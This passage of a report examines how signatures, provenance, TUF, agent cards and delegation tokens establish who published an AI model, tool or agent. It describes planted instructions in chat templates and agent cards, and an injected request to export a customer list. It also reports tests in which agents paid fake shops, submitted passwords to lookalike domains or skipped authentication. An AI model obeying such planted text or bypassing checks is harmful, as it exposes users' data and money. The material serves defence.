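5. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public record to which anyone can add entries but from which nobody should be able to remove them. The signer publishes proof of the log entry along with the signature.

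6. The user's software checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry. It then compares the identity and the login service named in the certificate with the ones the user expects. The log shows that the signing took place while the certificate was valid, so the check still works years later.

The stranger can complete the first five steps with an email address at fernpost-mail.example. Only the comparison in step 6 will expose them.

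Sigstore's *Security model* states that Fulcio accepts a valid token from a trusted login service as sufficient proof of identity. Anyone who breaks into Fernpost's account can therefore sign as Fernpost. The log cannot prevent this, but it lets Fernpost discover signatures it didn't make if somebody monitors it. A company that monitors the log only for its own name will not notice the stranger's signatures, because they are under a different name.

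### Signing a whole model

A model is a folder of files, and several of the attacks on Hugging Face users did not change the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing only some files, such as the weights, while people keep editing templates and settings. An attacker could then add a hidden instruction like timdedid's to the chat template without invalidating the signature on the weights.

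OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, can cover a model's whole folder. The signer lists all the files with their hashes and signs the list (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). If any listed file changes, the check fails. The signer can use Sigstore, an ordinary certificate or a plain key pair.

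IBM signs its Granite models this way, and its *Signature verification* explains how to check a model's signature. The user downloads the model and its signature file, then runs a checking program with two expected values, the Granite team's address at ibm.com and IBM's login service. The program recomputes the hashes, checks the signature and compares the signer with those values.

| What the user downloaded | Do the files match the signed list? | Did the expected IBM identity sign it? | Result |
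|---|---|---|---|
| The genuine model | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| IBM's model with one file altered and the old signature | No | Yes, but it signed the original files | Reject |
| An impostor's model, signed by the impostor | Yes | No | Reject |

Whether an impostor's model passes the check depends entirely on the identity the user tells the check to expect. Whoever published the fake Privacy Filter copied almost all of OpenAI's model card. Someone publishing a fake Granite could copy IBM's instructions just as closely, changing only the two expected values to their own email address and login service. A user who followed those instructions would see the check succeed.

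An impostor can also leave out the signature. To catch this, the user has to know that IBM signs the model and treat a missing signature as a failure. That is reasonable for the Granite 4.0 models, because IBM said they were signed when it released them in October 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*). But IBM still calls model signing experimental and warns that it may change.

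### Model hubs and catalogues

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The catalogue shows a "Signed" badge, and programs can also read the signing status. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* uses a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 as its example. The signature shows that NVIDIA published this copy. The model's path in the catalogue includes the word "meta", but the check does not use a key from Meta, so the user has to trust NVIDIA about the model's history before NVIDIA published it.

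Developers have tested a system that automatically signs each model when somebody uploads it to Kaggle. The system signs with the uploader's Kaggle identity, so an account imitating Meta's would get valid signatures in its own name. Kaggle, or the user, still has to know which account is Meta's. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) therefore goes too far when it says that users no longer have to guess whether a model came from "Meta" or a spoofed account.

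Hugging Face lets publishers sign individual changes to a repository, but at the time of a 2024 study it did not publish their keys, so outsiders had to rely on Hugging Face's own check of the signatures. A publisher can also put an OMS signature file in a model's repository, whether or not the hub checks it.

Companies that run models on servers often package them in the same format as container images. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that publishers have begun to sign models, but that checking the signatures at download is still manual. One exception is a Sigstore add-on that Red Hat includes in its signing product. If an administrator has marked a program for checking, the add-on checks the model's signature before letting the program start.

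### What build provenance adds

A signature on a package doesn't show how the publisher built the package. Somebody could have changed the code between the public repository and the finished file. Build provenance is a signed record of where a file's source code came from and which system built it.

*Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains how the main standards fit together. in-toto defines a format for signed statements about the steps in making software. Each statement identifies a file, usually by its hash, and contains a particular type of claim about it. SLSA uses this format for claims about builds. For a package built on GitHub, the SLSA record typically names the repository, the workflow and the commit (a saved version of the source code).

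According to SLSA's *Verifying artifacts*, the user's software should check that it trusts the build system, that the signature on the provenance (the record of how the package was built) is valid, and that the source and settings match what is expected. If the attacker behind the cloned Paperclip project had built a package from the clone, its provenance could truthfully have named getpaperclipai, and only someone who expected paperclipai would have seen a problem. To stop an attacker from changing the expected source to a fork they control, SLSA suggests requiring two people to approve such a change, asking users to approve it, or tying the package name permanently to one repository.

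Provenance also doesn't record everything needed to repeat the build. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from four registries and compare the results with the published files. Depending on the registry, 53% to 87% of the completed rebuilds matched, ignoring differences such as timestamps and documentation.

Packages with provenance matched more often when rebuilt, but mostly because their developers had better habits. When the researchers rebuilt the same packages with and without the recorded provenance, using it raised the share that matched by at most 3.6 percentage points. Sometimes the record named the commit that started an automated release, but the workflow changed the code before building it. A failed rebuild is therefore a reason to investigate, but usually not evidence of tampering.

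### Old versions with valid signatures

A signature can remain valid after the file becomes dangerous. The flawed version of mcp-remote is still authentic, so an attacker who controlled a download server could serve it instead of the repaired one. A plain file signature also doesn't cover the file's name, so an attacker could substitute one genuine file for another.

The Update Framework (TUF), a set of rules for distributing software updates, prevents both. It divides the signing among four roles with separate keys:

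| Role | What it signs | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that each role may use | Use of a key the repository never approved |
| Targets | The name, size and hash of each file | A different file under the same name |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current file lists | A mixture of old and new lists |
| Timestamp | A short-lived pointer to the latest snapshot | Hiding new releases by repeating old records |

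The user's software stores the highest version numbers it has received and rejects lower ones. It also rejects expired records, so an attacker can't keep sending it an old list.

Separate keys limit the damage from a theft. The timestamp key has to be online because it signs often, but somebody who stole only that key could not add a file. Operators can keep the root keys offline and require several people to approve any change, so somebody who stole one root key could not make a change with it alone.

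Sigstore uses TUF to distribute its own root keys to users' software. But TUF does not determine which publishers belong in a repository. If a registry has accepted the stranger's email tool, TUF will protect its delivery in the same way as Fernpost's.

None of these methods fully answers all four of the questions that people ask about a "real" tool:

| Method | Is it the intended tool? | Who published it? | Has it changed? | Is it safe? |
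|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature from an expected identity | Only if the user chose the right publisher and item | Yes | Yes, since signing | No |
| Transparency log | No | Reveals signatures made under a name | No | No |
| SLSA and in-toto provenance | Only if the user knows the right source | Names the source and build system | Helps trace changes made during the build | No |
| The Update Framework | Only if the user knows the right name | Shows which keys the repository approved for it | Yes, including a return to an old version | Only helps avoid outdated flawed versions |

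### Signed tool definitions

MCP tool definitions carry no proof of origin. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an extension in which the provider signs each tool's name, description, inputs, version and required permissions.

When a client first sees a tool, it checks the signature against the provider's public key and asks the user to approve the tool. It then pins the version and a hash of the definition, and asks again if either changes. The definition can also include a hash of the server's API contract, which formally describes the requests the server accepts and the answers it returns.

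Bhatt and colleagues say this makes simple impersonation computationally infeasible. It stops the stranger from signing as Fernpost, but not from signing a similar definition with their own key. The client has to know which key belongs to Fernpost. ETDI leaves this to the maker of the host application, a key registry or a certificate authority. A key registry open to everyone would also list the stranger's key.

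ETDI's hashes also might not detect one of the proposal's own examples, in which a wallpaper tool keeps its name and version number but starts searching the user's documents for financial information. Neither the tool's definition nor its API contract has to change, so every hash could stay the same. To block access to the documents, the host would have to enforce the permissions that the user approved, which is a separate part of the proposal.

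Bhatt and colleagues have published demonstration code. They acknowledge that the scheme needs broad adoption by tool providers and client developers, and that frequent approval requests could make it hard to use.

### How much software carries a signature

The most detailed comparison of signing across registries is now mainly of historical interest. For *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) examined packages with at least five versions. They counted signed files on Maven Central (for Java) and PyPI, signed image versions on Docker Hub, and signed changes on Hugging Face. These are the results for 2023:

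| Registry | Share signed | Share of signatures that were valid |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | 0.1% | 23.9% |

On Hugging Face, only 296 of about two million changes had a valid signature. On Maven Central and PyPI, problems with public keys caused over 99% of the failures. Many keys had expired, or the researchers could not find them. They counted an expired key as a failure even if it was valid when used to sign, which makes the results look somewhat worse. All signatures on Docker Hub were valid because its signing tool doesn't let anyone upload a bad one.

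Registry policy seems to have had the most influence on how much publishers signed. Maven Central required signatures. Signing on PyPI declined after the registry made the feature less visible in 2018, and PyPI removed it in 2023. The researchers found no effect from well-known attacks such as SolarWinds. Publishers who had signed once were much more likely to sign again, which the researchers take as evidence that starting is the hard part. But the same pattern would appear if some publishers cared more about signing than others.

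PyPI has since switched to attestations, signed statements based on Sigstore. PyPI (2025) reports that 17% of uploads that year included one. Solarin and colleagues found that in 2026, only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages on npm, PyPI, RubyGems and Crates.io (for the Rust language) had an attestation for their latest release.

These figures are compatible because PyPI counted uploads, and active projects upload often, whereas Solarin and colleagues also counted packages that nobody has updated for years. Among npm packages with regular releases, Santos-Grueiro found signed provenance for 51.4% of the popular ones and 25.9% of a more random selection. An agent that installs mostly popular packages will therefore see provenance fairly often, but many genuine packages lack it, so a missing record alone is weak evidence that a package is fake.

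### The first-contact problem

A user who has never dealt with Fernpost may not know whose signature to expect. NVIDIA instructs users to download its certificate from its own web address, so the first signature check is no more trustworthy than that web connection. But a user who keeps the certificate can later check copies from any source.

Users install the checking program from PyPI by name, so it has the same problem. NVIDIA recommends comparing the package's hash with a known value to guard against typosquatting, but the user also has to find a reliable copy of that value.

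One way to get the first keys to users is to ship them with software they already have, as web browsers do with their lists of certificate authorities. Another is trust on first use, in which the software records the first signer it sees and warns the user if the signer changes. This limits the risk to the first download. But if that download came from an impostor, the software will accept the impostor's next version and warn about the genuine one.

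The software also has to store the right details. Santos-Grueiro tested this on 165 packages with at least two Sigstore-signed releases. Comparing the full identity in each certificate produced at least one alert for 75.8% of the packages, largely because the identity included a branch or version label that often changed. Without that label, the share fell to 13.9%. A tool can avoid most of these false alarms by storing the repository and workflow and accepting any version label.

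### Lost keys and compromised publishers

A publisher who loses a long-lived signing key must sign the next release with a new one, which makes the release look like an impostor's. Someone who steals the key can sign malicious releases until users learn to reject it. Sigstore avoids most of these problems because it needs each key only once, but the publisher then depends on a login account, which can also be lost or stolen. TUF lets the holders of the existing root keys approve replacements, so users' software can accept new keys without establishing trust from scratch.

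No signature scheme can distinguish a publisher's honest release from a malicious one made with the publisher's own systems. In 2024, attackers published malicious versions of Ultralytics, a popular Python package for computer vision, including two through the project's genuine build workflow. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers published through the projects' own approved workflows.

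Attestations can still help after such an attack. Martin-Jones writes in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that they let investigators trace the malicious activity at Ultralytics. A missing attestation can also be a warning, as when the attackers later used a stolen access token to upload two more versions of Ultralytics that bypassed the usual workflow.

The package manager pnpm has an optional rule based on this idea, which blocks a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than that of an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro applied the rule to 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks with stolen credentials, and it caught 17. The other 24 belonged to packages that had never published such evidence, so there was nothing to compare. The attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the rule by adding their own evidence, because the rule checks what kind of evidence a release has but not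 whose it is.

The rule also has a drawback. It blocked the latest versions of 1.6% of the most popular npm packages and 7.6% of recently updated ones. One security fix that a maintainer had published by hand caused 14 of the 16 failures among the popular packages.

Waiting a day before installing any new release would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, because registries usually removed them within hours. A short delay seems to protect users from this kind of attack better than comparing evidence does, though it also holds up urgent fixes.

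### Quantised copies

Many people run a quantised copy of a model, often made by someone other than its developer. Quantising stores the weights less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. The developer's signature on the original file doesn't cover the copy. Whoever converted the model can sign the copy, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest converter's signature would be just as valid.

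A better check is to repeat the conversion and see whether the result is identical. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, and none recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion. GGUF has no field for the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings, which can affect the result.

The missing details can sometimes be recovered. For four repositories that described their conversions unusually well, Liu and Tsai worked out two further settings and reproduced seven of eight quantised files exactly. They recommend that converters sign a list of all the inputs, including the original weights, the settings and the chat template, so that anyone can repeat the conversion.

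An exact rebuild would have exposed the program that Mir2k added to the end of the model files. A malicious chat template is harder to catch because the rebuild will reproduce it if the converter lists it as an input. The checker then has to compare the template with the original developer's. A rebuild also can't help if the original weights are harmful.

### If nobody checks

According to SLSA's *Verifying artifacts*, provenance "doesn't do anything unless somebody inspects it". Few people will follow NVIDIA's procedure, which involves finding the exact model version, downloading the model, signature and certificate separately, and running another program. pnpm's rule is easier to use, but Santos-Grueiro found only 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned it on, and 37.1% of those exempted some releases from it.

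Registries can do some of the checking for their users. PyPI (2024) found that many of its old signatures were impossible to verify, and it now rejects any attestation that fails a check at upload. An accepted attestation links a file to the repository that produced it, but does not prove that the repository belongs to the company the user had in mind.

Signatures are useful even if not every user checks them. If one researcher notices an unexpected entry in a transparency log, or a release without its usual provenance, the registry can remove the release for everybody. But somebody has to look, and users who install the release before the registry removes it are still exposed.

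An agent's host could check every download automatically, which would remove most of the effort, but somebody still has to tell it which signer to expect. If the host takes that name from the tool's own listing, the check will succeed for both Fernpost and the stranger.

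## How an agent can prove which agent it is

When an agent hands work to another company's agent, it needs evidence of who is answering at that moment. A signature on a downloaded file doesn't provide this. The other side needs similar evidence about the caller. For example, if an agent asks Fernpost, the invented email company, to send a small firm's invoices, Fernpost has to work out whose agent is asking and whether the firm's owner allowed the request.

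### Five things a credential might establish

A credential is evidence about an agent that somebody else can check. People often speak of "agent identity" as if it were one thing, but a credential can support at least five separate claims:

| Claim | Typical evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Stable identifier: this is the agent Fernpost dealt with last week | The same key or web address as before | Who runs it |
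| Operator: a particular company runs it | A certificate from someone who checked the company | Whom it is acting for |
| User: it is acting for the firm's owner | A token issued after the owner logged in | What the owner allowed |
| Authority: it may send invoices | A signed grant with limits and an expiry date | Whether this request is sensible |
| Running software: it uses a certain model or code | A report from secure hardware | How the software will behave |

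Suppose the owner's agent is allowed to email existing customers. It follows an instruction hidden in a message and asks Fernpost to export the whole customer list. The agent is genuine, the first three claims are true, and it may be running exactly the software its operator installed. Only a check of its authority can stop the export, and only if the grant distinguishes sending mail from exporting contacts. A grant to "use my Fernpost account" would let the request through.

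An agent's description of its skills is not good evidence for any of the five claims. For example, another developer might build an invoicing agent and copy Fernpost's description because the two services are similar, but publish the agent under their own name, domain and key. Every credential is accurate, and the agent isn't impersonating anyone. But a caller that recognises agents by their descriptions might send it work meant for Fernpost, and a filter that treats copied text as proof of fraud would block an honest service.

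Many companies can't yet support even the claim that an agent has a stable identifier. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared access keys. If five agents share a key, the service they call cannot identify which of them made a request.

### An ID for each running agent

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, which roughly means each chat session. Two sessions with the same model can behave differently, for example because an attacker has hijacked one. The ID would combine a unique identifier with attributes such as the company running the system, its safety documentation or its past incidents. The paper compares it to an aircraft's tail number, which is used to look up that plane's maintenance record.

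An attacker can alter an ID on its way to the recipient, invent an ID and attribute it to a reputable issuer, or attach somebody else's genuine ID to their own agent. Encrypted connections prevent attackers from altering IDs in transit, and issuer signatures let recipients detect invented ones. An attacker can still copy a signed ID, so the recipient also needs proof that the ID belongs to the agent presenting it. Even if all this works, the recipient has to trust that the attributes the issuer put in the ID are accurate.

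Some cloud services already tie an agent's credentials to the environment where it runs. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google Cloud's Vertex AI Agent Engine gives each agent its own identity and binds that identity to a trusted runtime environment, so that another agent cannot reuse a stolen credential.

### What an agent card shows

Under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an operator describes its agent in a card at a fixed path on a web domain. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the card to include a name, a description, a list of skills and the addresses where the agent accepts requests, among other fields. The provider's name and a signature are optional.

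Cards are usually public, so anyone can copy one. An exact copy on another domain would still send callers to the original agent, so an impostor has to change the address. Ghumare calls this shadowing. An agent that finds both cards in a catalogue would see the same name, skills and provider but different addresses.

A genuine card can also contain exaggerated claims. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, found one at emc2ai.io that included the claim, addressed to models, that its agent "should be the top recommendation" for certain cryptocurrency requests. They looked for cards on 36.1 million domains and collected 310 valid ones. Two reviewers judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The reviewers read only the cards' text, so the labels don't show how the agents behaved or whether the named providers ran them.

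The researchers also tested whether a language model could screen cards before an agent reads them. GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards but also 14 harmless ones, so more than a third of its alarms were false. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged almost half of the harmless cards. GPT-5.5 did better when the researchers planted attacks in copies of 60 real cards. It caught 97% of the attacks and flagged one of the originals. The planted attacks were probably easier to spot than the borderline marketing language in many real cards.

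### What a signature adds to the card

To sign a card, the operator puts it in a standard form, so that differences in spacing or field order don't matter. The operator then signs the result with a private key and adds the signature to the card, along with the key's name and, optionally, a web address for the public key. The caller's software puts the card in the same form and checks the signature.

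If a stranger copies Fernpost's signed card and changes the address, the old signature no longer matches. The stranger can remove it, because signing is optional, or sign the altered card with a new key and add a link to the matching public key. The specification lets callers fetch the key from that link, so software that accepts any link will find the stranger's signature valid. To detect the forgery, the software has to use a key it already associates with Fernpost or require that the link lead to fernpost.example.

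A signature helps most when the card arrives through a catalogue or another agent. If the caller fetches the card directly from fernpost.example, the encrypted connection already shows which domain supplied it.

A stranger who controls fernpost-mail.example can publish an agent card there that names Fernpost as the provider. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, calls a published card impossible to fake because only someone who controls a host can put a card there, but controlling a host doesn't prove that the publisher is the provider named on the card.

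### How widely operators use cards

A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026 and moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August. The foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back the protocol and that it is in production use, for example between Huawei's phone assistant and the agents inside apps. The foundation hosts A2A, so it has an interest in presenting the protocol as successful.

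Public cards are still rare. Lane checked hosts listed in a catalogue of software interfaces and found 65 providers with a card among the 20,185 hosts that responded, or about 0.3%. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found a far lower rate across ordinary domains, one in 116,000. The rates differ mainly because companies that offer software interfaces are more likely to offer agents. Both surveys would miss agents that companies use only internally or inside an app, so they don't contradict the foundation's account.

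Lane also reports that only 10 of the 65 cards passed every check against version 1.0, but the checks seem to follow older rules. Lane lists the use of the supportedInterfaces field as a fault, though version 1.0 requires it, so the real number of conforming cards may be higher. Neither survey reports how many cards were signed.

### One exchange from start to finish

No single standard covers a whole exchange between two companies' agents, so this example combines A2A with Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard for signing web requests, and OAuth, a widely used standard for letting a program act on someone's account. The owner's agent runs on the servers of a fictional company, Larkdesk.

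1. Discovery. The owner tells the agent to use fernpost.example. The agent fetches Fernpost's card from the fixed path on that domain and learns where to send requests and which kinds of login Fernpost accepts.

2. Key lookup. If the card has a signature, the agent's software finds Fernpost's public key and checks the card. It stops if the key belongs to a different domain.

3. Signed request. The agent signs its request with Larkdesk's private key and includes the web address where Larkdesk publishes its public keys. Fernpost fetches the key from that address, checks the signature and makes sure it hasn't expired. For more certainty, Fernpost can send a challenge, a random value that the agent has to include in a new signature. Somebody who had recorded an earlier request could not answer the challenge.

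4. Authority. The agent presents an OAuth token that Fernpost issued when the owner logged in and approved the connection. Fernpost checks that the token is still valid, that it was meant for this agent, and that it covers sending invoices to these customers.

5. Revocation. If the owner ends the arrangement, Fernpost cancels the token. If somebody steals Larkdesk's signing key, Larkdesk removes the public key from its website, but services that have stored a copy may go on accepting it.

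The minimum signature in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) covers the site's name but not the page, the action or the contents of the request. Anyone who captures such a request can reuse its signature for a different request to the same site until the signature expires. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. In step 3, Larkdesk should therefore also sign the action and a hash of the contents, or someone who could read its traffic might replace the invoices.

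Fernpost also has to record which address supplied each key. If it stored a key from a stranger's address without recording that address, the stranger could sign a request with the key but give Larkdesk's address, and Fernpost would attribute the request to Larkdesk. The draft therefore requires software to look up the address and the key together.

Revocation is the weakest step. The draft has no way to notify services that a key has been stolen, and its sample key file sets their copies to expire after a day. Short-lived signatures limit the reuse of a captured request, but a thief with the private key can sign new requests until those copies expire.

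### Passing authority from one agent to another

If an agent logs in with its user's password, the service can't tell the two apart. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked tokens instead. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and the third records the user's permission for that agent to act within stated limits. The service can then check those limits, and an investigator can later distinguish the user's actions from the agent's. The design extends OAuth and a related login standard, so companies could add it to their existing systems.

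MCP now supports part of this for tools. The Singapore Consensus describes how agents can carry credentials with limited permissions on a user's behalf, and how a company's existing login system can control which tools the agents can access.

Longer chains are harder. Suppose Fernpost's agent asks another company's agent to check the customers' addresses. The new grant should allow no more than Fernpost's own grant, which should allow no more than the owner approved. If *A*₀ is the set of actions the owner permitted and *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on are the sets that each agent in turn passes on, then every set has to lie within the one before:

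*A*₀ ⊇ *A*₁ ⊇ *A*₂ ⊇ …

Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth handles a single handover well, but no standard in use lets the last service verify a whole chain of them. The address checker may therefore know that Fernpost sent the request but be unable to confirm that the owner allowed it.

Narrow limits also can't prevent every misuse. If an agent emails the right customers but puts the wrong bank account on their invoices, it is still acting within its permission to send invoices. The owner could require approval for any change of bank details, but only if they had thought of that risk.

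NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents, and NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Otsuka and colleagues wrote in April that the concept paper named five areas of work but gave no guidance on building anything. In October, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) still described the identity work as something NIST had started. It also separates identity from reliability, since a credential can show who is acting and with what authority, but not how well the agent does the job.

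### The main designs and what they rest on

Each design starts from a trust anchor that the checker accepts without further proof, and the anchors differ more than the cryptography does.

| Design | Trust anchor | What it mainly establishes | Specification in late 2026 | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Name Service | A web domain and a registration authority | Domain and declared software version | Individual draft, April 2026 | GoDaddy runs a registry |
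| Web Bot Auth | The web address that publishes the key | Same sender as before | Working-group draft, September 2026 | Cloudflare checks signatures |
| Decentralised identifiers with verifiable credentials | Issuers the checker accepts | Whatever the issuer attested | General web standards | Demonstrated with agents |
| NANDA index | The index and issuers of signed facts | Where an agent is and what others attest about it | Research design, 2025 | No usage figures |
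| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa's approval of the agent | A recognised shopping agent | Public specification, 2025 | No usage figures |
| Google's AP2 | Keys that sign for the user and merchant | Authority for a purchase | Public specification, 2025 | Google Cloud and PayPal are building on it |

The draft *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a registration authority that checks whether an operator controls a domain. The operator gets an ordinary web certificate for the domain and a second certificate that names the agent's software version. The authority also records each registration in a public log. At the bronze level, a caller checks only the web certificate. Silver adds a comparison with a record in the domain name system, and gold adds a check of the log.

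In the draft's opening example, a company's agent has to pay $50,000 to a supplier, and an attacker has set up a lookalike domain with a valid certificate. ANS only partly solves this. The attacker controls the lookalike domain, so they could register it and pass even the gold check. The payer still has to know the supplier's real domain, unless the supplier has added an optional identifier for its legal entity. ANS does more about domains that change owners, because the authority repeats its check at every renewal and must revoke the old registration if it detects a new owner.

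Courtney and colleagues' draft was due to expire in October unless renewed. GoDaddy, which sells web domains and helped write the draft, released an early version of its registry in November 2025, according to kenhuangus's *Analysis of Agent Name Service Frameworks*. GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation* now gives an address for production use. *GoDaddy Pledges to Submit ANS Service to Linux Foundation* reports that the company has promised to hand the project to the foundation.

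Meunier and Major deliberately designed Web Bot Auth so that a valid signature shows only that someone with a key published at a certain address signed the request. It does not show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A website can still use the signature to recognise a well-behaved agent and apply the same limits to it each time, which is difficult when agents identify themselves only by a line of text that anyone can copy.

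The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards, has a working group on the design. The group planned to submit its specifications for approval by the end of April 2026, according to the blog post *web-bot-auth*, but was still revising them in September. The web security company Cloudflare already checks the signatures for its customers.

**Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials.** A decentralised identifier is a name used to look up its holder's public keys without depending on one central registry. The keys may be on a website or a blockchain, depending on the type of identifier. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about the holder. For example, a chamber of commerce could issue a credential stating that a key belongs to Fernpost. Fernpost's agent would present the credential and prove that it holds the key. The caller still has to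 decide whether to trust the chamber of commerce, so the identifier alone doesn't solve the problem of first contact.

Both are general standards from the World Wide Web Consortium, and researchers have tried them with agents. In one experiment described in *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), two language-model agents could authenticate each other this way but sometimes agreed to skip the step. Ordinary software should therefore enforce the check, so that a model cannot skip it.

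NANDA, a project that began at MIT, uses a small index record to help callers find an agent. The record points to a longer signed document that describes the agent's abilities and operator, and outside parties can vouch for the claims in it. This could help where a domain alone doesn't provide enough information. But a stranger's agent could have an index record too, so callers would still depend on whoever vouched for that agent.

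Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, a payment scheme, builds on signed web requests. An online shop checks the agent's signature against keys from Visa, so it doesn't have to investigate each agent itself. AP2, another payment scheme, focuses on what the user has authorized. The user signs a "mandate" that sets out what the agent may buy, and the merchant signs the contents of the cart, so both can later show what they agreed to. A shop could use both schemes, because an approved agent can still buy something its user didn't want.

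Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* lists both schemes among payment projects that range from draft standards to launched products. The listing does not show how many purchases either one handles.

### Is identification worth its costs?

Chan and colleagues think IDs make the most sense where an agent could do serious damage, such as when it moves money or contacts people. With IDs, a service could stop a malfunctioning agent without blocking every user of the same product, and someone harmed by an agent could find out who ran it. Several objections remain even in these cases.

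**Privacy.** An agent that uses the same ID everywhere could reveal what its user reads and buys. Designers can reduce this risk by using IDs that identify the operator but not the user. Meunier and Major advise against tying keys to individual people. IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft for A2A cards, would let an agent reveal only some of its signed details to each recipient. These measures work well for a company like Larkdesk, whose key covers many customers, but do little for someone who runs an agent on their own domain, because that person is both the operator and the user.

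*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users. For example, an attacker who knows which agent handles a company's payments knows where to send hidden instructions.

**Gatekeeping.** If shops admit only agents that Visa has approved, or websites block everything without a signature, small developers could lose access to much of the web. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments and want services to remain open to agents without IDs, perhaps with lower limits on how much they can do. Meunier and Major state that websites can't infer anything about a sender from a missing signature. Shops and websites don't have to follow this advice. Chan and colleagues point out that encrypted web connections became the norm without central enforcement, largely because browser and search engine companies pushed for them. Signatures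 could become compulsory in practice in the same way.

**Cheap new identities.** An operator whose agent gets blocked can register another domain and start again. Web Bot Auth is designed for honest agents that want to be recognised, so it doesn't prevent this. A service can make it less profitable by limiting what new agents can do. Suppose a domain costs $10 and a service lets each new agent send 20 emails on its first day. A spammer who earns five cents per email would make $1 before being blocked, for a loss of $9. If the limit were 1,000 emails, the spammer would make $50, for a profit of $40 on each new identity. Low limits also slow down honest newcomers, so some services may prefer to ask for proof of a registered company. Systems that limit each human to one account are hard to apply to agents, because one person may have good reasons to run many.

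**Proof of the running model.** None of the credentials described so far shows which model is answering. An operator can register one model and switch to another while keeping the same domain, keys and certificates. ANS requires a new registration after every software change, but the authority records the version the operator declares and cannot see the code that runs. Otsuka and colleagues describe a similar limit in SPIFFE, a system that issues short-lived credentials to running programs. SPIFFE can confirm that a connection comes from a trusted process, but not what that process will do next.

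Secure hardware could help by signing a report on the program it has loaded. Courtney and colleagues leave this for future work. Even a perfect report would only identify the software, which does not guarantee how it will behave, because the same model can give different answers to the same question or follow an instruction hidden in a document. For the firm's invoices, Fernpost's responsibility for the result probably matters more than which model it uses. Proof of the model matters more when somebody has tested or certified a particular version.

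### How much agent impersonation has been documented

There is much less evidence of agents impersonating other agents than of fake packages and tools. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues report no card that posed as another company's, but their reviewers might have missed one, because a faithful copy on the wrong domain would have looked harmless to someone reading only the text.

Ghumare calls shadowing a case from the field, but names no victim, date or platform. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues cite an experiment, run in a test environment, in which altered cards sent agents to attacker-controlled addresses. The $50,000 payment in the ANS draft is a made-up example. These sources offer demonstrations and scenarios involving agent cards, but no documented theft.

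This may be partly because there are few public cards to copy. Attackers also have easier methods. The fake Postmark server and the cloned Paperclip skills got access to users' data without impersonating another agent, because users had installed them and their own agents used them.

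## How an agent should decide whom to trust

Registry checks and credentials provide evidence about a counterparty, but that evidence still has to be weighed before an agent hands over a password or a payment. In tests from 2025 and 2026, language models often identified a fraud when asked about it, yet went along with it while doing a task.

### False shops and lookalike domains

In an early test, the security company Guardio built a fake Walmart shop and told Comet, a Perplexity browser with an agent that clicks links and fills in forms for the user, to buy an Apple Watch. Comet sometimes paid with the user's saved card details, and at other times refused or asked the user to complete the checkout. Guardio's *Scamlexity*, dated August 20, 2025 by Moonlock's *AI browsers are clueless about phishing and scams, study finds* (2025), gives no counts, so the test doesn't show how often Comet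 failed.

In a second test, Comet opened a link in a fake Wells Fargo email and helped the user fill in the login form on a phishing page. Because the user had delegated the task, they never saw the sender's address, which did not belong to a bank and might have alerted them to the fraud.

*1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes a broader test by 1Password, which makes a password manager. Eight models worked through 30 office scenarios with simulated email, web pages and a password vault. Their safety scores ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Opus 4.6. In one scenario, a link to a shared document led to a login page on a domain that resembled the company's own. Claude Opus 4.6 fetched the user's password, submitted it, and only then warned that the domain was a lookalike.

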